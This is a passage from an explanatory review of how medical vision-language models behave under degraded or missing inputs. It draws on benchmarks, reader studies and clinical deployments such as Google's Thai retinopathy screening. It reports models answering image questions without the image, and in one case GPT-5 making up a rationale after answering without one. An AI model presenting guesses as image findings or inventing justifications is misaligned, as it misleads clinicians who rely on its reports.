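Five hundred questions are enough to establish Gemini's drop of 36 points but not to rank the more stable models. Suppose a perturbation makes 10% of MedGemma's answers switch between right and wrong. The 95% interval around a 3.1-point drop would then run from about 0.3 to 5.9 points. Averaging over many perturbations narrows the interval only somewhat, because the questions remain the same. Results for a single kind of image are even less precise. If the questions were divided equally among eight kinds, each would have about 62 questions and an interval of ±12 points.

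### Are stable captions a sign of robustness?

Degrading the images hardly changed the quality of captions, as measured by the scores Cui and colleagues used. BLEU fell by less than 0.02 for every model, even at high severity, and by 0.013 for MedGemma. Cui and colleagues suggest that captions rely on the general content of an image, which noise and blur leave intact.

That could be true, since a blurred chest X-ray is still recognisable as one. But a model can get much of its BLEU score from phrases that fit almost any chest X-ray, and BLEU is poor at detecting clinical errors. The score could therefore stay stable even if the captions had become clinically useless.

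Testers could separate the two explanations by also scoring each caption against the reference for a different image of the same kind. Suppose captions score 0.30 against the right references and 0.27 against the wrong ones. Only 0.03 of the score then depends on details specific to the image. If noise lowers the score against the right references to 0.28, the drop of 0.02 is less than 7% of the total but two thirds of that 0.03.

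*VLM-RobustBench* applies the same idea to accuracy. Its relative corruption error divides the drop by the benefit of having the image at all:

Relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

Cui and colleagues do not report a run without images, which would help in interpreting MedGemma's drop of 3.1 points on medical questions. If removing the image lowered MedGemma's score by 30 points, noise would have destroyed about a tenth of the image's value, but if it lowered the score by only 6 points, noise would have destroyed about half. The smaller drop is realistic because Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma models often gave the same answer when a blank image replaced the radiograph.

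### Does worse-looking mean harder?

*VLM-RobustBench* (March 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on general images, so its figures do not apply directly to medicine. The main results come from nine models in the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They answered 869 questions from MMBench, which depend heavily on the image, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which depend more on reasoning.

How bad an image looked was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Mild glass blur, which displaces pixels slightly as frosted glass would, lowered accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points on average. Severe darkening, which leaves a tenth of the brightness, lowered it by 1.6 points, although a breakdown in the same paper gives 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL models. Strong JPEG compression lowered accuracy by less than 1 point for the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models. The largest losses, 26 to 34 points,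 came from extreme upsampling, which resizes the image by a factor of 6 and fills in pixels by interpolation.

The paper suggests, but does not test, that shifting or resampling pixels disrupts the small square patches into which these models divide an image, while darkening and compression leave the patches mostly intact. If this is right, it matters for medicine, where software routinely resizes images.

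Part of the mismatch comes from comparing severity levels across different perturbations. Within one type of perturbation, severity predicted accuracy loss better, with an average rank correlation of 0.71 on MMBench but only 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. Glass blur was an exception, doing more harm at the mild setting than at the severe one. The designers also judged the visual order themselves instead of asking viewers to rate the images.

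Chance probably explains some of the weaker correlation on MMMU-Pro, since another set of 532 questions could give a different order. The paper rules out sampling variance because each run used fixed random seeds, but fixed seeds only make a run repeatable. On MMBench, an average of 2.8% of answers to the 869 questions switched between right and wrong at low severity. That is enough for chance alone to move a score by about a point in either direction, and many of the measured losses were no larger.

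Reasoning at length before answering, as many newer models do, does not seem to make up for a damaged image. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% when it answered directly, and its reasoning version scored 50.0%. Under the strongest upsampling, their scores fell to 26.3% and 26.9%, so reasoning gave almost no advantage.

Lin and colleagues found related evidence in wrist radiographs. When they applied a standard technique that strengthens local contrast and can make fine structures easier to see, their fracture model missed more fractures. Across the other degradations, though, accuracy broadly followed SSIM. The study tested one image-only network on one task, so it does not refute the finding for vision-language models.

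### Radiologists and networks on blurred mammograms

A drop in a model's score does not show whether the perturbation removed the evidence or the model failed to use evidence that was still there. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by testing radiologists and image-only networks on the same blurred mammograms. Ten radiologists each read 720 examinations and marked each breast as malignant or not.

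The blur had nine severity levels, from none to very strong, expressed as a length on the breast itself. At a setting of 1 mm, a pattern that repeats every millimetre keeps 61% of its contrast, and one that repeats every half millimetre keeps 14%. Each radiologist saw each examination only once, at a random level, so nobody could recognise a blurred case from having seen a sharper version. The networks read every examination at every level.

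This design leaves most combinations of radiologist, case and blur level empty. Makino and colleagues filled the gaps with a statistical model:

P(reader says malignant) = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability. The terms stand for the type of lesion (b), the individual breast (μ), the effect of the blur level on that type of lesion (γ) and the habits of the individual radiologist (ν). Including these terms separates the effect of blur from differences in how hard the cases are and how cautious the radiologists are. The researchers then measured how far apart the predictions for malignant and non-malignant cases were at each blur level.

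The researchers analysed two groups of lesions separately. Blur made both radiologists and networks worse at recognising malignant microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. With soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blur had almost no effect on the radiologists' performance but clearly worsened the networks'. When the researchers pooled the two groups, this difference disappeared, and radiologists and networks appeared about equally robust.

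Networks trained and tested on blurred images separated malignant from non-malignant soft tissue lesions about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. The blur had therefore left enough evidence to classify these lesions, and the original networks had failed because they had not been trained on blurred mammograms. For microcalcifications, training on blurred images helped only slightly, which suggests that the blur had removed evidence needed to classify them.

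In another experiment, seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the examinations. Blurring only the area outside these regions harmed the networks' performance on soft tissue lesions about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks apparently used fine detail in parts of the breast that the radiologists had not found suspicious.

That detail may be relevant. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) filtered out coarse structure and kept fine detail, roughly the reverse of blurring, and showed the results to 34 radiologists. At two of four filter settings, overall performance was unchanged, and the radiologists became better at picking out mammograms of women who developed cancer two to three years later. At the other two settings, overall performance fell. Removing part of an image can help expert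 readers with some cases, and a stronger filter is not always worse for them.

The main limitation of the blur study is that it included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, which gives about 33 readings by radiologists at each blur level. A moderate loss of performance could go unnoticed in so few readings. All the mammograms also came from one institution, and the networks predate current vision-language models.

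### Radiologists and classifiers on noisy ultrasound

*DreamOn* (Lerch, Huber and colleagues, 2024) compared four radiologists in Bern with ResNet-18, a small image-only network, at classifying breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. Each radiologist read 210 images, 30 at each of seven levels of Gaussian noise, with the noise doubling from one level to the next. The researchers chose the highest level so that most of the networks would do no better than guessing (about 33%).

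The network trained on 600 images, either alone or with another 600 that were altered or artificial. The extra images were rotated, flipped or brightened copies in some versions and blends of two images in others. The new method, DreamOn, used an image generator to create images between two classes, such as 20% benign and 80% malignant, which forces the network to learn from borderline cases.

The radiologists did better than all the networks at high noise. DreamOn narrowed the gap but did not close it. The highest noise level was set at the point where most networks fail, so the size of the gap there is weak evidence about networks in general. Still, the radiologists' advantage indicates that very noisy images contained usable information the networks had missed.

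The comparison between radiologists and networks has several weaknesses. The test set had only 90 images, so radiologists who read 210 must have seen some of them at more than one noise level, and remembering a clearer version may have helped them. Makino and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each case once. The networks were trained on very few images, and none of the training methods added noise. Training on noisy images might have removed much of the gap, as training on blurred mammograms did for soft tissue lesions. A large vision-language model could also behave very differently from a ResNet-18 trained on 600 images.

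### What a reader study adds

In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same degraded images as the model. Most directly, this checks whether the images still support their original labels. In the invented effusion test, model A scored 74% on noisy chest X-rays at level 3 and 68% at level 5. Suppose radiologists read the same X-rays. If they score 94% at level 3, the images still contain the evidence needed, and lost evidence doesn't explain most of the model's errors. If they score 52% at level 5, close to guessing, they can no longer see the effusion, and testers should accept abstention.

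However, radiologists may fail even when the image still contains the information they need. In the mammogram study, networks trained on blurred images coped better with blur than the radiologists did when looking for malignant microcalcifications. Radiologists have had little practice with heavily degraded images, and a network may use patterns that people cannot see. The answer is therefore recoverable if radiologists succeed, and probably unrecoverable if both they and a network trained on that kind of damage fail.

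Reader studies can also show whether clinicians and models make errors on the same images. Suppose a radiologist and a model each get 80% of 200 noisy images right, so each makes 40 errors. If they get the same 40 images wrong, a radiologist who checks the model's answers has little chance of catching its mistakes. If their errors are independent, they would both get about 8 images wrong, and the radiologist would have been right about the other 32 that the model got wrong. The accuracies are the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a clinic that relies on a doctor to catch the model's errors.

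MediMeta-C, MedFM-Robust and *VLM-RobustBench* include no human readings of the degraded images. When MedGemma's grounding accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, it is therefore unclear how many of the structures it failed to locate would have been visible to a radiologist.

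## Does the model notice when its input is not enough to answer?

When a model loses part of its input, it should still answer about as accurately as before if the rest is enough, and abstain if it isn't. In the running case, a model that loses the referral note should still answer Yes from the radiograph. A model that loses the radiograph should abstain, because the note makes an effusion likely but does not confirm one. It could usefully reply that no radiograph has arrived and that the note suggests an effusion.

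A test needs some cases with enough information to answer and some without. If it had only one kind, a model could pass by always answering or always abstaining.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A random guess on a question with five options scores 0.2 points on average, while an abstention scores zero. Selecting models by accuracy therefore favours those that never abstain, even on questions that nobody could answer from the input.

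Testers can correct this by subtracting w points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then gains p − w(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above w/(1 + w). With w = 1/4, the threshold is 20%, so random guessing among five options gains nothing on average. With w = 4, the threshold rises to 80%. Choosing w is a clinical judgement about how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than none.

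Even when testers count abstention as the right answer, they have to let the model abstain, which many multiple-choice prompts do not.

### Journal questions without their images

Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested models on quiz questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question has a short text, one or more images and a list of possible answers. The table shows accuracy with and without the images for five models from 2024 and 2025. The last two columns cover 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image.

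| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
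| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

Without images, GPT-5's accuracy on the NEJM questions fell from 80.89% to 67.56%. On the JAMA questions, a good model should keep most of its accuracy without images, because clinicians in the study judged that the text alone is enough to answer most of them.

The 175 questions, by contrast, may contain no more text than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 still got 66 of them right without the image, when random guessing among five options would get about 35. If it answered a share x correctly without guessing and guessed the rest at random, then x + (1 − x)/5 = 0.377, which gives x = 22%, or about 39 questions. GPT-4o, which often refused to answer, got only 6 right. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and a refusal scored zero, GPT-5 would score 66 − 109 = −43, assuming it answered every question. GPT-4o would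 score close to zero if nearly all its other responses were refusals.

The prompt told the models to reply only with one of the options, so a model had to break the instructions to abstain. GPT-5 might be more willing to point out a missing image in ordinary use. GPT-4o was not fully consistent either. In one published example, it diagnosed a subdural haematoma, a bleed around the brain, without an image.

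Gu and colleagues also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which let the models abstain, but still counted the original diagnosis as the right answer. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 45.7%, while o3's fell to 34.3%. A model that ignores "Unknown" has four options left, so random guessing would score 25% instead of 20%. GPT-5's gain of 5.2 points is about the same size as that increase. In the paper's three printed examples, only GPT-4o chose "Unknown".

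The paper's overall robustness score treats refusals inconsistently. One part penalises any loss of accuracy when the image is removed, so GPT-4o's refusals on NEJM lower its score. Another part penalises accuracy above chance on the 175 questions, so refusing to answer those gets full marks.

### Memory, cues in the text or base rates?

The models may have memorised some of the questions, because many are available online with their answers. In the published examples, the models usually still chose the right diagnosis after the researchers shuffled the options, so any memory was of the diagnosis and not the letter. Shuffling lowered GPT-5's score without images by 10 questions, which Gu and colleagues interpret as reliance on the position of the answer. But it raised the score with images by 8 questions. They say this rise may be random variation, but the fall could be random too.

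The options may also reveal the answer. Someone who writes a question about dermatomyositis, a disease of the skin and muscles, will probably choose wrong options that resemble it, so the right answer may be the one that has most in common with the others. To test this, the researchers replaced wrong options with ones from unrelated questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 33.1% with one replacement, 29.2% with two, 24.3% with three and 20.0% with all four. With images, it rose to 90.9%, because unrelated options are easy to rule out by looking at the image.

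This result makes base rates an unlikely explanation. If GPT-5 had simply favoured common diagnoses, it should have kept some of its advantage over chance, since options from other questions are probably no more common on average. The test doesn't separate memory from cues, because replacing the options removes both the resemblance between them and the familiar list that might have triggered a memory.

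A doctor can legitimately use base rates, for example to suspect an effusion from the referral note, but would be wrong to present that suspicion as something seen in the image. Gu and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 answered without an image and then, when asked to explain, made up a rationale.

The scores of models that Kahl and colleagues trained without images are another measure of cues in the text. These models averaged 72% on closed questions about orthopaedic images in OVQA. Efficiently fine-tuned models that also had the images scored about 18 points higher. The gap was 33 points on SLAKE, which has mixed radiology images, and only 11 on the chest X-ray questions in MIMIC-CXR-VQA. On up to a quarter of the chest X-ray questions, the model with images gave a worse answer than the one without. Few of these questions repeat, so Kahl and colleagues suspect that the image encoder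 misses fine detail in the radiographs.

### Swapping the image

Gu and colleagues also chose 40 NEJM questions whose answers depended on specific visual features. They replaced each image with one showing a condition listed among the wrong options, so that option became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. The researchers conclude that many models rely on learned pairings of images and answers.

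The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. A model that always repeated the old answer would score zero after the swap, but GPT-5 got just over half right. Some errors also look like misreadings of the new image. In one question, the new image changed the correct answer from a Chiari malformation, in which brain tissue extends into the spinal canal, to an aneurysm, but all five models answered Paget disease, a bone disorder. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret. Counting how often the models gave the old answer would separate the two kinds of error.

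### Brain scans without the tumour

Khoramfar and colleagues reduced the risk that the models had memorised the questions by using scans from several hospitals instead of a public benchmark. They also told the models to answer "UNSURE" if the findings were ambiguous or insufficient. The 90 patients had either glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, or a metastasis, which has spread there from elsewhere. Tissue samples had confirmed each diagnosis. The models received a series of MRI slices, either T1 with a contrast agent, which highlights active tumour, or T2, which shows fluid and swelling.

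Two neuroradiologists outlined the tumour and the swelling around it, and the researchers then removed every slice that contained any part of either. The typical contrast-enhanced scan had 20 slices, 8 of which showed the lesion. A reader cannot tell the two cancers apart from the remaining slices, so the right answer is "UNSURE". The table gives the abstention rates on the full and reduced scans.

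| Model | T1 with contrast, full | T1 with contrast, lesion removed | T2, full | T2, lesion removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 8.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.0% | 41.1% | 10.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.3% | 68.9% | 28.9% | 98.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.3% | 23.9% | 34.4% | 72.2% |

In all other cases, the models named a cancer. On contrast-enhanced scans without the lesion, Gemini-2.5-Pro named a cancer for 58.9% of patients (95% interval 49% to 69%) and MedGemma-27B for 76.1%. Gemini-2.5-Pro was also the most accurate model on the full contrast-enhanced scans, at 80.0% against 72.2% for GPT-5.4, but its higher accuracy did not make it better at recognising that the lesion was missing.

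All four models abstained more often after the researchers removed the slices showing the tumour, but it is less certain how much of the increase came from the missing tumour. A shorter series might itself make a model more cautious, and the researchers did not remove an equal number of tumour-free slices as a control.

Even GPT-5.4's abstentions would be an unreliable sign of missing slices if incomplete scans were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 contrast-enhanced scans lack the lesion slices. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would abstain on about 15 of these and name a cancer for the other 5. It would also abstain on about 32 of the 980 complete scans, which would account for about two thirds of its abstentions. Some of those 32 abstentions could still be reasonable, because the two cancers are hard to tell apart even on a complete scan.

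The same study tested the opposite demand by changing the presentation while keeping all the evidence. The table shows the flip rates.

| Change | GPT-5.4, T1 with contrast | GPT-5.4, T2 | Gemini-2.5-Pro, T1 with contrast | Gemini-2.5-Pro, T2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slices in reverse order | 5.6% | 14.4% | 11.1% | 21.1% |
| Slices in random order | 11.1% | 11.1% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Lesion slices first | 3.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
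| Lesion slices last | 7.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| The two cancers named in the opposite order | 5.6% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Instructions reworded | 5.6% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 11.1% |

The smallest rates, 3.3%, correspond to three patients, and repeating the unaltered run might change as many answers. The largest, 21.1%, is harder to explain that way. MedGemma-27B was much less stable. Naming the two cancers in the opposite order changed its answer for 59.1% of patients on contrast-enhanced scans and 67.8% on T2 scans.

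When a different slice order changed an answer, the new answer was rarely "UNSURE", and for GPT-5.4 it never was. A doctor who saw only one of GPT-5.4's answers would therefore have no warning that another slice order might have produced a different one. Reversing the slices also made GPT-5.4 change which side of the brain it placed the tumour on in up to 20.5% of T2 cases.

### Can a model screen its own images?

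A hospital might ask the model to rate each image before interpreting it and reject those with low ratings. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) tested how well models rate images. The researchers, at the University of Tübingen, asked 16 open models to rate images from MediMeta-C from 1 to 5, without any training for the task.

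Pixelation lowered the average rating most, by 20.58% (from about 3.33 to 2.65 on the five-point scale), and changes in brightness lowered it least, by 0.81%. The small effect of brightness may be appropriate, because a moderate change leaves most of the information intact.

Other results are harder to defend, because two models rated mammograms higher after the researchers added impulse noise. InternVL-14B's ratings rose by 31.4% on a set of calcification images, and InternVL-8B's rose by 30.8% on a set of mass images. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the models mistook the noise for signs of disease. This is plausible because calcifications and impulse noise can both appear as tiny bright specks, but the study did not test it.

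No single cut-off would work for all models and image types. The average rating of clean images ranged from 1.52 for LLaVA-Mistral-7B to 3.99 for MedGemma-27B. Averaged over the models, clean mammograms scored about 2.4 to 2.5 and clean OCT scans of the retina scored 3.64. Pixelation lowered the OCT ratings by 34.4%, to about 2.4. A cut-off that rejected the typical pixelated OCT scan would therefore also reject many clean mammograms.

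The ratings also depended on how the prompt described the image. The researchers showed the models clean images with one added sentence. Saying that the image came from a world-class institution raised ratings by 17.15% on average, and saying that it came from an old device lowered them by 14.7%. The effects went in opposite directions, so adding a sentence can't by itself explain them. A screening tool has to judge the image it is given, even though old devices may well produce worse images on average. MedGemma-27B, which responded most consistently to image damage, lowered its ratings by 37.7% when told that the device was old.

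These results are evidence against using an untrained model's rating to decide whether its own input is good enough. A hospital that did so would need, at a minimum, to leave the institution and device out of the prompt and set a cut-off for each model and type of image. Even an accurate quality rating would not show whether the model can answer a particular question, because the same blur can hide a small finding and leave a large one visible.

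Training for the task seems to help. In *MedQ-UNI*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe faults in CT, MRI and PET images and to recommend "Good", "Usable" or "Reject". Its judgements of quality scored 1.84 out of 2, compared with 1.73 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 1.56 for GPT-4o and 1.40 for MedGemma-27B. However, GPT-4o assigned the scores, and the test used simulated faults like those in the training data. The score also does not show how many unusable images the model would fail to reject.

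### When a whole channel is missing

Sometimes a model should keep predicting even when an entire source of data is missing. A monitor in intensive care, for example, can't stop estimating a patient's risk each time an electrode comes off. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models that combine several signals, using nine datasets of heart recordings, sleep recordings, intensive care records and similar data. It either removed whole channels or cut gaps into every channel, at rates of 20% and 50%.

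Losing whole channels lowered the AUC more than gaps did on seven of the nine datasets. For example, the FuseMoE model predicted intensive care outcomes with an AUC of 0.811 on complete data, 0.794 with half of each signal missing and 0.736 with half of the input streams missing. A model can use the rest of a signal that has a gap, but it has to make up for a missing channel with information from the others.

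How well this works depends on how much information the channels share. In a standard ECG, software calculates four of the twelve leads from two others. When half of the leads were missing from ECG recordings, the AUC of the model ShaSpec fell only from 0.865 to 0.846. But a small average drop can hide errors on patients whose disease shows in only a few leads. If those leads are missing, the model should flag this, and MuteBench does not test whether it does.

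Filling in missing data can make a model perform worse. Zheng and colleagues trained a generative model to reconstruct ECG signals one lead at a time. At the 50% rate, filling gaps raised the AUC of another model, Flex-MoE, from 0.706 to 0.744, but filling in whole missing leads instead of leaving them at zero lowered it from 0.707 to 0.678. When a whole lead was missing, the generator had no signal to work from, so it produced an invented one. A generator that used the other leads might do better.

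These figures probably understate the effect of an unexpected loss, because the models were trained on data with the same kind and rate of missingness. MuteBench also supplies images and text as precomputed lists of numbers, so it tests how a model combines its inputs, not how well it interprets a damaged image.

Missing channels are at least easy for software to detect. A channel that is present but badly degraded is more dangerous, because the model may trust it. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, gave each source a learned reliability weight r between 0 and 1. The source's influence on the combined estimate is:

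influence of source k = r_k τ_k / (1 + Σ r_m τ_m)

Here τ is the source's precision, which is high when the model's uncertainty about what the source shows is low, and the sum includes only the available sources. Suppose a radiograph has a precision of 4 and a set of blood tests has a precision of 1. With both weights at 1, the radiograph's influence is 4/6, or 67%. If its weight falls to 0.1, its influence drops to 0.4/2.4, or 17%.

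This model predicted death within 48 hours with an AUC of 0.869 on complete data and an average of 0.798 across all incomplete combinations of sources. A simpler model without the weights scored 0.860 and 0.754. When the researchers corrupted one source instead of removing it, AUC fell by 0.014 for the weighted model and 0.013 for the simpler one, so the weights gave no visible benefit against corruption on average. Palo and colleagues report that the weights responded differently from source to source and could fail under severe degradation. They had trained the weights only to improve predictions, without showing the model which inputs were damaged.

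## How are real clinical images and records degraded, and how often?

Hospitals know more about faulty radiographs than about other degraded images and records, because staff usually record why they rejected a radiograph. A radiographer checks each new image on a screen and, if it is unusable, rejects it and takes another. *AAPM task group report 305*, guidance from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, defines a reject as an exposure that adds to the patient's radiation dose but produces no image for the radiologist. A repeat is an extra image that the radiologist does see, taken, for example, because the patient's lungs were larger than the detector.

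### Radiographs

Bantas, Sweeney and Mdletshe (2023), in *Digital radiography reject analysis*, counted rejected images in two New Zealand departments between February and May 2021. Staff rejected 7.86% of 47,046 images in one department and 5.91% of 29,279 in the other. The review article *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* describes a count by Jones and colleagues in which staff rejected about 9% of radiographs in a year (6,002 of 66,063).

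Poor positioning caused 77% of the rejects in that count, and exposure problems caused 10%. The standard reasons that staff could select did not include noise. In a Ghanaian department, cut-off anatomy, wrong patient positioning and wrong beam centring together made up 86.5% of rejects, according to *Image Reject Patterns in Computed Radiography* (2025). The same article cites an older study in which positioning and cut-off anatomy caused 45% of rejects at a community hospital and 56% at a university hospital.

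The review also describes a Nigerian study by Sadiq and colleagues, in which staff rejected 37% of chest radiographs, more often because of exposure than positioning. Underexposure accounted for 36% of rejections, overexposure for 24%, cut-off anatomy for 22% and rotation of the patient for 5%. Underexposed images are noisy, so a noise test is more relevant to a department like this one than to those in New Zealand or Ghana.

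Benchmarks do little to test for poor positioning, the most common fault. None of the seven perturbations in MediMeta-C involves it. MedFM-Robust rotates, scales and shifts the finished image, but when a patient turns, the heart, ribs and lungs overlap differently on the detector, and no calculation on the flat image can reproduce that. Cropping can imitate cut-off anatomy quite well. If the radiograph in the running case ended just above the base of the left lung, it could be perfectly sharp and still be useless for answering the question.

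### CT and MRI

Noise in low-dose CT is mostly intentional. Radiologists in low-dose lung-screening programmes have accepted more noise in return for less radiation, so a test of a model for such a programme should treat that noise as the normal condition.

Movement is a bigger problem in MRI because one series of images can take minutes. The scanner collects the data for a slice piece by piece. If the patient moves between pieces, the reconstructed image contains displaced copies of the moving structure, called ghosts, which look different from motion blur along a straight line. How much patients move depends on their pain, confusion and breathing, so a rate of movement measured in healthy outpatients would probably be too low for an emergency department.

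### Retinal photographs

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, depends on photographs taken through the pupil. A photograph is ungradable if a reader cannot judge from it whether the disease is present. Published rates of ungradable photographs vary widely. Trained nurses in a Madrid screening programme took 7,454 photographs in 2019, and *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) kept the 7,195 that staff had found gradable, excluding 3.5%. *Replication study* (2018) cites an estimate that 25% of the photographs in a public collection from EyePACS, a source of many training images, are ungradable. These ungradable photographs may be out of focus, too dark or too bright.

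Camera type and pupil size explain part of the variation. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, doctors used a hand-held camera to photograph the eyes of 700 people with diabetes. At least one eye was ungradable in 31.0% of them before eye drops widened their pupils, and in 11.4% afterwards.

Readers also have different standards for image quality. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* found that individual readers in one programme called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. An ungradable rate therefore depends on the reader's caution as well as the quality of the photographs.

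### Google's screening system in Thailand

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known account of how poor images affect an AI system in use. Over eight months, researchers from Google regularly visited 11 Thai clinics that were trying out the company's image-only system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, where they observed and interviewed nurses.

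Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Nurses normally photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's system identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

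Google's eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images taken in the clinics. Google had trained it on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold, to protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) mentions blur and dark areas, which can hide the parts of the eye that the system needs.

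When an image was rejected, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they could see no disease in the rejected photograph and thought the trip pointless. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system processed the images remotely. No test of degraded images would have revealed this problem. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. With one photograph per eye, that is two to three minutes per patient. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

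A perturbation test would count the system's rejections as correct abstentions if the photographs were truly too poor to grade. A nurse who sees no disease in such a photograph may be wrong, because a dark area can hide it. But each abstention created a burden that an accuracy score does not measure. During the study, the researchers stopped automatically referring every patient with ungradable images and had eye specialists review the images and the patient's records first. They later held workshops in which nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists helped design the workflow around the system at future sites.

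The Thai study's observations and interviews could document delays and unnecessary journeys, but not whether more people lost their sight than under the old arrangement, with its wait of up to ten weeks. *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* therefore goes further than the evidence when it cites the study as a case where an AI tool reduced the quality of care. Some nurses also benefited. Beede told *MIT Technology Review* that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

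### Later deployments

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a clinical study of a deep learning system at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked the same images. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, but this includes referrals for disease and poor eyesight as well as for ungradable images. The study also excluded people who could not have both eyes photographed, so it probably underestimates the problem of image quality.

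The system is now in large-scale use in India, where it had screened more than 600,000 patients by the time of a check published in March 2025. That study, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), used a random sample of 4,537 photographs taken at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. The system classified 947 of them as ungradable, compared with 596 for a panel of ophthalmologists. The panel could therefore grade at least 351 of the photographs the system rejected, which gives some support to the Thai nurses' complaint. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases on the gradable images. Its developers had set a strict quality threshold to achieve such accuracy.

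Other products have different thresholds. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested IDx-DR and RetCAD on the same patients at a German diabetes centre, without widening the pupils. IDx-DR did not grade 25.5% of the patients because their images were poor. RetCAD flagged poor images from 7.0% but still scored them. An AI system at a health centre in Moga, India, had the opposite fault from Google's. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable and the system identified only 4 of these.

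| Setting | Ungradable according to people | Ungradable according to the AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil Nadu, India (Brant and colleagues) | 13.1% of photographs | 20.9% |
| Karlsburg, Germany (Poschkamp and colleagues) | 29.1% of patients, including 5.7% with no photograph | IDx-DR 25.5%, RetCAD 7.0%, both excluding patients with no photograph |
| Moga, India | 7.3% of eyes | 0.6% |

IDx-DR's published accuracy at Karlsburg depends greatly on which patients are counted. Among patients it could grade, it detected 90.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy. But it gave no result for 130 of the 313 patients with such disease, because their photographs were poor, incomplete or missing. It correctly identified 165 of the 313, or 52.7%.

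In the lower figure, a missing result counts as a missed case, which is too harsh if the clinic refers every patient without a result to an ophthalmologist. The clinic would then find 295 of the 313 cases, but it would refer 900 of the 1,716 patients, 571 of them because they had no result. Better photographs could prevent more of these referrals than a more accurate model could.

### Missing and shortened text

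Clinical text has its own faults, and they are harder to count. A computer can easily find an empty field in an imaging request, but a wrong entry, such as "right" where the doctor meant "left", can be found only by comparing the request with the patient's record. Truncation imitates neither fault well, because it removes the end of a text that was complete and correct.

Truncation does imitate a limit on the length of a field. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, allows only 64 characters in the field that gives the reason for a requested procedure. If software cut the referral note in the running case to that length, it would read "A 71-year-old woman with heart failure has been breathless for t", and the mention of faint breath sounds at the left base would be lost. A hospital can count how many of its requests exceed such a limit, and a tester who knows the limit can reproduce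 the truncation exactly.

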